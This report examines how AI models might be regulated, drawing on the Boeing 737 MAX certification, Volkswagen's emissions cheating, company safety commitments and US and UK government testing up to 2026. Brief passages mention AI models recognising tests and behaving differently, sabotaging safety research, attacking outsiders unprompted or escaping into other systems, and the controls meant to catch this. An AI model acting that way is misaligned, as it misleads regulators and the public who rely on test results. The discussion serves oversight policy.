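The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, and a few dozen FAA employees supervised them. The Boeing employees knew the aircraft far better than an outside inspector could, but their salaries and promotions depended on the company whose work they were checking.

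Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down automatically. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new one without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they needed that training, so it had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

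The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds if the MCAS software went wrong. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds, a delay he judged would be catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about that result and did not report it. Boeing also concealed MCAS from airline pilots, and the committee's Democrats concluded that everyone who worked on the plane could see the pressure to keep to the schedule, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

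The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after six minutes, killing 157 (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)). After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left unfixed. The FAA had the power to ground the plane, and that estimate justified doing so, but it warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the plane only after the second crash.

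Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. But in January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but did not end delegation. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts for it, and these employees may contact its engineers directly. Managers who interfere with them face fines. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate approval of critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. In early 2024 an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing's arrangements had improved but that retaliation through pay and layoffs was still possible.

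AI companies know their models much better than any government agency does, so an AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate to them. An embedded evaluator would have much of an employee's access, and could report bad news more easily if someone other than the company controlled their pay and career. The 737 MAX also shows that a regulator needs the results of failed tests, which the company may prefer not to share.

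Such failures are rare. No crash of a large American airliner killed everyone on board between February 2009 and January 2025. Certification, pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigations all contributed to this record, and researchers cannot easily separate their effects. But the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, according to *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026).

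### How Volkswagen passed the emissions test

A car maker gets its EPA certificate largely by testing cars in its own laboratory, and the EPA repeats some of the tests. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Every car follows the same pattern, so the results are easy to compare, but manufacturers also know in advance exactly how their cars will be tested.

Volkswagen used its knowledge of the emissions test to cheat. Software in its diesel cars monitored the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on when the readings matched a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen sold nearly half a million of these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year onwards,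 and about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads. In 2013 researchers put portable equipment in three cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

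University researchers found the discrepancy. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but they still emitted too much on the road. The company confessed in September 2015, only after regulators had threatened not to certify its 2016 models, which would have kept them off the market.

The affair cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. In terms of the incentive condition, the penalty was enormous, but the company had escaped detection for about six years and may have expected to keep escaping it. European regulators added a road test with portable equipment in 2017, and the EPA warned manufacturers that it would also test cars in ways they could not predict.

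Someone at Volkswagen had to write the cheating software, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently without anyone intending it. AI regulators would need an equivalent of the road test, such as monitoring real use, which is harder for outsiders to arrange. Anyone can rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but researchers who pay for access to a model see only the answers it gives them, not those it gives other customers.

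Despite the cheating, compulsory emissions limits have worked well over the long run. The EPA estimates that new cars emit about 99% less of the most common pollutants than cars did in 1970. The limits gave engineers a measurable target, and Volkswagen's fraud was discovered because nitrogen oxides are easy to measure on the road.

### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would have companies release AI models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Two weeks later, Trump postponed signing an order on AI and cybersecurity because, he said, he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026)). The order he signed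 in June made testing voluntary.

That month Amodei argued that AI now most resembled cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted a regulator modelled on the FAA, with the power to block or reverse a release. But cars, airplanes and drugs differ from AI models in several ways.

A pill stays the same after approval, but an AI company can change a model's training, safeguards and tools from one week to the next. The FDA's rules for medical devices that contain AI partly address this problem. According to R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance*, a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, explain how it will test them and assess their effects, and then make them without a new application. An AI regulator could use the same method for routine updates and require new tests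 for larger ones. It would still need to define which models the law covers. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, Merlin Stein, a co-author of the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the FDA as a model for AI, said "frontier AI" is hard to define because its meaning keeps changing.

The FDA also approves a drug for a particular disease and group of patients, so it can weigh the benefits against the risks. Nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model, so the AI Now Institute argued that the FDA's approach would work best for finished applications and poorly for the models underneath them. The FDA has run into the same difficulty with medical AI. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical journal's warning that some AI tools can do too many tasks to fit rules based on a device's intended use. In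 a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that its traditional methods may be difficult to apply to generative AI (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

A narrower rule would avoid part of this problem, because a regulator can test whether a model can break into well-protected networks without knowing all of the model's uses. But such a rule would leave out other harms and give the regulator no way to weigh the danger against the model's benefits.

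Drug trials also measure outcomes that doctors can observe, such as survival, in people who resemble future patients. The worst harms from AI may never have happened before, and many would fall on people who had never used the model. Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of FDA deadlines, discussed these problems with Carson Ezell in a 2024 paper, also called *An FDA for AI?* They concluded that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier models badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, the harms may spread from one person to others, and many companies are involved in building and using a model. But they thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable.

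Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, made the more basic objection that AI models are closer to speech or software than to drugs, and American law rarely requires government permission before publication. He also warned that officials could use the approval process to punish companies they dislike, and that models released abroad would remain available online. The comparison with speech is weaker for a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself. His warning about political abuse is stronger, because the more a decision depends on an official's judgement, the easier it is to hide a political motive.

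Castro's point about time is less convincing. He argued that models take months to develop, while the FAA needs years to review an aircraft. But drug trials take years largely because researchers must wait to see what happens to patients. UK AISI could run about 500 simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra without that wait. An AI review could still take a long time if the agency had too few staff or the results were unclear, but the testing itself would not need years.

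Opponents of formal approval may also object to informal control. Londoño (2026) objected to an FDA for AI, but argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that the Trump administration had created something like one without the safeguards. The administration had used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models that summer, although its testing programme was officially voluntary. He argued that a law passed by Congress would require the government to publish its reasons and allow companies to appeal.

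Both formal and informal systems need tests that people trust, and AI lacks the decades of research behind drug trials and crash tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, observed that the necessary measurement methods, thresholds and assessment institutions mostly did not exist yet. Much of the science of drug testing developed because the law demanded evidence, though the gap in AI could still be a reason to wait. The AI Now Institute cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Congress required proof of efficacy in 1962, and the FDA did not define an adequate, well-controlled trial in detail until 1970.

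## Have AI companies kept their promises about testing?

American AI companies have mostly set their own conditions for releasing models, whereas American drug makers must satisfy a regulator before they sell a new product. The AI companies set these conditions in promises to the White House in 2023, in promises to the British and South Korean governments in 2024, and in safety frameworks that they can rewrite. They have kept some of these promises and missed a few deadlines. They worded many other promises so loosely that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

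### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). One was to have both their own staff and independent experts attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) "for all major public releases of new models within scope". Another was to publish a report on every significant new release within scope, including the safety evaluations they had done.

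The promise covered only models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" meant July 2023, the promise covers almost every leading model since, but if it meant the day of release, it doesn't cover a new model that only matched a rival's. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

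Neither version set a deadline for the report, a minimum amount of testing or a test result that would stop a release. They also didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023). The Biden administration called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies meant them to last until such rules came into force.

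Sixteen companies promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. xAI signed this time, as did China's Zhipu. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), they agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

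That last promise is easy to check because it has a date attached. The promise to withhold a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The signatories also allowed themselves to change their approaches, provided they explained why in public. A company could therefore publish a strict limit, loosen it when a model came close, explain the change and still claim to have kept its promise.

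The frameworks made these promises somewhat more specific. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three companies and found that all three had set conditions for halting development and deployment, and that they typically planned tests during training, before deployment and after it. By early 2025, 20 organisations had agreed to the Seoul commitments, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. About a dozen had published a framework by that spring, some only as drafts.

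### Half the points

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined a year later. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

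The companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reports on capabilities and safety | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
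| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The 92% is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, yet earned points for a promise they could not break. Without that promise, the overall average falls to about 47%.

The results on testing are worse than the totals suggest. Seven of the 16 companies showed that they had red-teamed their main model internally, and eight showed that outsiders had done so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every kind of risk on the White House's list. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations.

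A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate proof, so it may have kept the promise in private. The companies had committed to public reports under only one of the eight headings, and there are good reasons not to publish details of how a model is protected from theft. The scoring also required a lot of judgement. The two researchers agreed on 76% of their first scores, whereas two people awarding points at random at the same overall rate would have agreed on about half. The paper also contains a mistake. It gives Palantir, a data analysis company, zero in one place and full marks in another for protecting weights, which is why the last row of the table has two averages.

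Wang and colleagues checked whether a report existed at the end of 2024, but not whether it came out before customers got the model or whether its tests were any good. This is the larger gap for the question of release pressure. They also could not tell whether the promise had changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. But the forum's members are among the largest developers and were all in the first group to sign, so they may already have been doing more of this work.

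### Reports that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish one once the model was generally available. It published a short report on 16 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, and Google answered that it was honouring them.

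Google can reasonably argue that it did not break the wording of the 2023 or 2024 commitments, because neither set a deadline for publishing the report on a particular model. Its defence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" is weaker, because people outside the company were already using the model and the label did not change any danger it posed.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson said the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one. The next day, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI decides which of its models are frontier models, so it also decides when the promise applies. It had an argument for leaving out GPT-4.1, since its stronger model o3 came out that week with a full report. But developers could build products on GPT-4.1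 straight away, and less capable models can also have faults.

OpenAI listed six earlier releases as examples of this practice, but two do not fit it well. The full safety report on GPT-4o came out almost three months after the model's launch in May 2024, and the one on deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web searches, came out about three weeks after the tool went on sale.

xAI missed a deadline that it had set itself. It published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the French summit. The draft covered only future models that were not yet in development, and in it xAI promised a revised version within three months. The date passed in May without a public explanation. In July xAI launched Grok 4, again with no safety report. An adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. The finished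 framework and a report on Grok 4 appeared on 20 August, more than three months after the deadline for the framework and six weeks after the launch.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. The group said OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for models with that level of cyberattack ability. OpenAI, interpreting its own rule, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

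A company that publishes its report late may still have tested its model. Google said it had tested its model, and xAI's adviser said the same about Grok 4. But when a report arrives three weeks after launch, the company can benefit from releasing early before outsiders can notice a skipped or careless test. Companies have also been late in giving governments access to their models. Four developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before deployment. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet provided access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

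### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

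Three of the conditions impose some constraint, and outsiders could check whether the change was announced as required. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model adds less risk. The condition therefore becomes easier to meet just when it is needed.

A clause like this is defensible because, as in the Stag Hunt, a threat to match a rival's carelessness can keep both companies careful. But the threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing. The clause also means that one reckless company, even one that never signed anything, can release all the others from their promises.

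In the same update, OpenAI stopped using the framework to evaluate how persuasive its models are, although recent ones had already reached its "medium" level of risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said the framework would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and that it would handle persuasion through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. If a company withdraws a testing promise before its next model arrives, it has not broken the promise, and a compliance study would find no violation.

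Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others did not.

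Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains a narrower promise to delay. It applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic's chief executive estimates that American companies are at most a few months apart, so this promise may never apply.

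Anthropic argued in the policy that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. The company had hoped its first policy would lead others to adopt similar ones and perhaps shape the law, but it said this had worked only in part (The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*).

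A company in the payoff table that expects its rival to skip the tests would reason the same way. This reasoning may be right, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise based on a forecast. Every other company can make the same forecast, and is more likely to do so after seeing a company with Anthropic's reputation for caution do it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. He argued that people had relied on those commitments when making important decisions, and he called the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The earlier version had warned that Anthropic might revise its key promises if other developers did not make similar ones, so on a strict reading the company broke nothing.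 But a promise that lapses when competitors refuse to match it does little to protect the public when competition makes that protection necessary.

Anthropic does not think such promises are enough either. It wrote that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case was adequate. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators, according to Semafor.

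### Frameworks that change with the models

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's fifth version in less than five months, took effect on 8 July 2026. Some of its duties are easier to check than the old promise to pause. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed in public. It must also share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees.

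Outside checks are more limited. Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, asks for one. A review that the trust requests may stay private. About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a third party to check whether the company followed its own procedures, but not to review the results. Auditors of the same kind made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents at American chemical plants.

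Anthropic also sets itself dated goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One was to find ways round its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that a failure could have been identified, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and announced the result.

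Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated definitions of the thresholds at which a model can automate AI research or help develop new biological and chemical weapons. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

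OpenAI's framework of April 2025 was still in force in August 2026, when the company said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The company was also strengthening its monitoring and adding safeguards earlier in development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

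Google published a third version of its framework in September 2025. Meta published its first in February 2025, and xAI published its first complete one in August 2025.

A company can have good reasons to revise its framework. A threshold set in 2023 may be wrong for a model built in 2026, and OpenAI says its rewrite made its framework stricter. But a company usually knows its next model's test scores before anyone else does, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it moved a threshold because it had learned something about the risk or because a model was about to cross it.

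## How does voluntary government testing of AI models work?

Several companies let American and British government testers examine some of their models before release, under agreements the companies chose to sign. In 2026 the White House added two more voluntary arrangements: a June order on early access to models with strong hacking abilities, and the Accord that six companies signed in September.

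### Five companies and CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Biden administration had set up the institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI. It kept testing models, however, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

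CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after their public release and do other research with the companies. Its tests focus on national security risks, and developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

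The ability to run classified tests is the clearest advantage a government tester has over a private one. A company can't easily judge whether its model's advice about a nuclear weapon is correct, because the people who know aren't allowed to tell the company, but those people can check the model's answers for CAISI.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. That is about two a month if all of them came after the first agreements in August 2024. The total may include tests done after release and repeat tests of the same model. In its announcement, NIST did not name the models or give results. It also did not say how long its testers get with a model, or whether any company had delayed or changed a release because of the findings.

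CAISI also depends on the administration in power. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out four days into the job, according to Axios. An agency whose director can be removed that quickly may find it hard to give a company or the White House unwelcome results.

### Britain's agreements

Britain started earlier, launching its institute in November 2023, though most of the developers that promised early access to their models at that month's summit were slow to give it. The government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These cover much besides testing, such as the use of AI in public services, and they don't legally oblige a company to hand over a model.

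UK AISI tests for more than the national security risks that CAISI has announced as its focus. Besides hacking and weapons, it has tested whether models would attack outsiders without being told to, and whether they would sabotage safety research. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden, described the British government's role in testing as more institutionalised than the US role planned under Trump's June order, though still voluntary.

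The two institutes have published some of their work. In late 2024 they issued joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, each published after the model's release. UK AISI has since published detailed results for several leading models, including GPT-6 Astra. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which required no agreement because anyone can download the models.

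Test results published after a model's launch can inform customers and other researchers, but they come too late to affect the decision to release it. Before the launch, testers can only report their findings to the company, which decides whether to act on them. Companies often do. OpenAI, for example, fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. But no agreement let UK AISI delay the release of GPT-5.5 until the institute had verified the final safeguards.

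### The order of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set out a more formal procedure, but only for models that are good at hacking. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyberattack abilities, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

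While a company that takes part is developing a model, it can ask the government whether the model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The company and the government choose these partners together, aiming to make critical infrastructure more secure. The company can then release the model to everyone else when it likes.

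Trusted partners get early access because a model that finds security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. A bank or power company that can use the model first can repair some of the flaws in its own systems before criminals get the same tool. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs. The waiting period could therefore make the public safer even if the government's tests revealed nothing new.

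The order is much weaker as a check on whether a model is safe to release. It sets a maximum of thirty days' government access, so a company could comply by giving one day. The company doesn't have to wait for a result before releasing the model, and a bad result doesn't prevent release. The order also wouldn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

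CAISI's part is also small. The order doesn't mention it by name, and its parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the framework. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on which models are covered. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone, but outsiders will find its reasoning harder to check than a civilian agency's.

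Earlier drafts set the early access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A company with a three-month lead would lose all of it by waiting 90 days while its rivals did not, and about a third of it by waiting 30 days.

### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for developing or releasing an AI model. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called this the most important clause in the order because it ruled out an "FDA for AI", an idea that had been circulating in Washington for weeks.

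The clause prevents officials from using the framework as the legal basis for a licensing system, but it doesn't take away any power they already have. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves the authority that other laws give government departments. Congress could still require testing, and some members have proposed making CAISI's role compulsory.

Companies may have reasons to take part even without a penalty for refusing. Levi and colleagues warned that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. Under the incentive condition, this disadvantage is a small commercial sanction, which will matter more to a company that sells a lot to the government than to one that sells mainly to consumers.

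### A framework kept private

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)). The White House briefed companies the next day. People familiar with the plans said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework.

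SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the briefing, but their attendance doesn't show that they agreed to hand over models. The clearest public example of the procedure is OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took place at the government's request before the framework was finished.

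The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. Published hacking tasks could help attackers, and a company could train its model to do well, or badly, on questions it had seen. Volkswagen was able to cheat on emissions tests because it knew exactly how the government would run them. But these reasons don't justify keeping the rules secret too. The government could publish how long testers get, what companies must hand over and who sees the results without revealing any test questions.

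Secrecy about the rules also favours large companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. Semafor noted that a company the White House had not briefed could find it complicated to decide whether to join. If the public doesn't know what participating companies agreed to do, outsiders can't tell when one of them breaks its promise, so its reputation doesn't suffer.

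### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the government issued a directive under its export-control powers, and Anthropic suspended the models for all customers. Customers regained access on 1 July.

American customers lost access too, even though export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign countries. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company that sells access online may not know the nationality of every user, so shutting off the service for everyone can be the only quick way to be sure of complying.

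On paper, the directive is compatible with the order. The order ruled out using the voluntary framework to create a licensing system, but the government issued the directive against particular models under a separate legal power. It also acted after the models were released, which made the directive more like a product recall than a refusal to approve a drug. The directive did not establish that other companies needed permission to release their models.

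In practice, the distinction may matter less to a company. If the government can take a model off the market three days after its launch, a careful company will want to know what officials think before it launches. The voluntary test is a way to find out, so declining it is risky. An interruption of 19 days would use up about a fifth of a three-month lead over a rival, and customers who already rely on the model may be angrier than customers who never had it.

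This gives the government more influence than the order suggests, but it is an unreliable way to get better testing. A company that gives the government 30 days of access has no guarantee under the order that it won't receive a directive afterwards. The secret benchmark that would define a covered model was not due until August, so Anthropic could not have used it in June to find out where the limit was. A company in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but that doesn't necessarily encourage it to test thoroughly.

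This case is the strongest support for Londoño's complaint that Washington had built something like an FDA for AI without the FDA's safeguards. Testing before release was voluntary, but the company was not free to decide whether to keep selling the model. The government may still have been right to intervene, since a model can be dangerous whether or not officials have published a threshold.

### The Accord's four layers

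On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page agreement describes four layers of control, most of them inside the company.

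Administration officials met the signatories again on 3 December to discuss how to put the Accord into practice. They agreed on the following dates, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What it should do | What the companies agreed to, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
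| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the others and make sure the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

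The Accord improves on a rule that applies only at release, because it also covers training. Such controls might catch another attack like the one on Hugging Face. But none of the four layers requires a company to finish its tests or wait for the auditor before a launch. None involves CAISI either, so a company could comply fully with the Accord without letting the government test its model.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who had negotiated binding security agreements with companies criticised the Accord for saying that its signatories "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place. The official said any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The Accord is also less detailed than the commitments companies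 made to the Biden administration in 2023.

The criticism is a little too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the signatories say "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The dates agreed in December are also specific enough to check. On 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and, if so, which one.

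The deadlines are loose enough that a company's board committee may well have no external audit to read at its first meeting. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December leaves only 31 days before the committee is supposed to meet, and the nuclear industry's inspectors need five or six weeks to prepare for, inspect and write up a single plant. The companies also write their own minimum standards, much as chemical companies set their own targets under Responsible Care.

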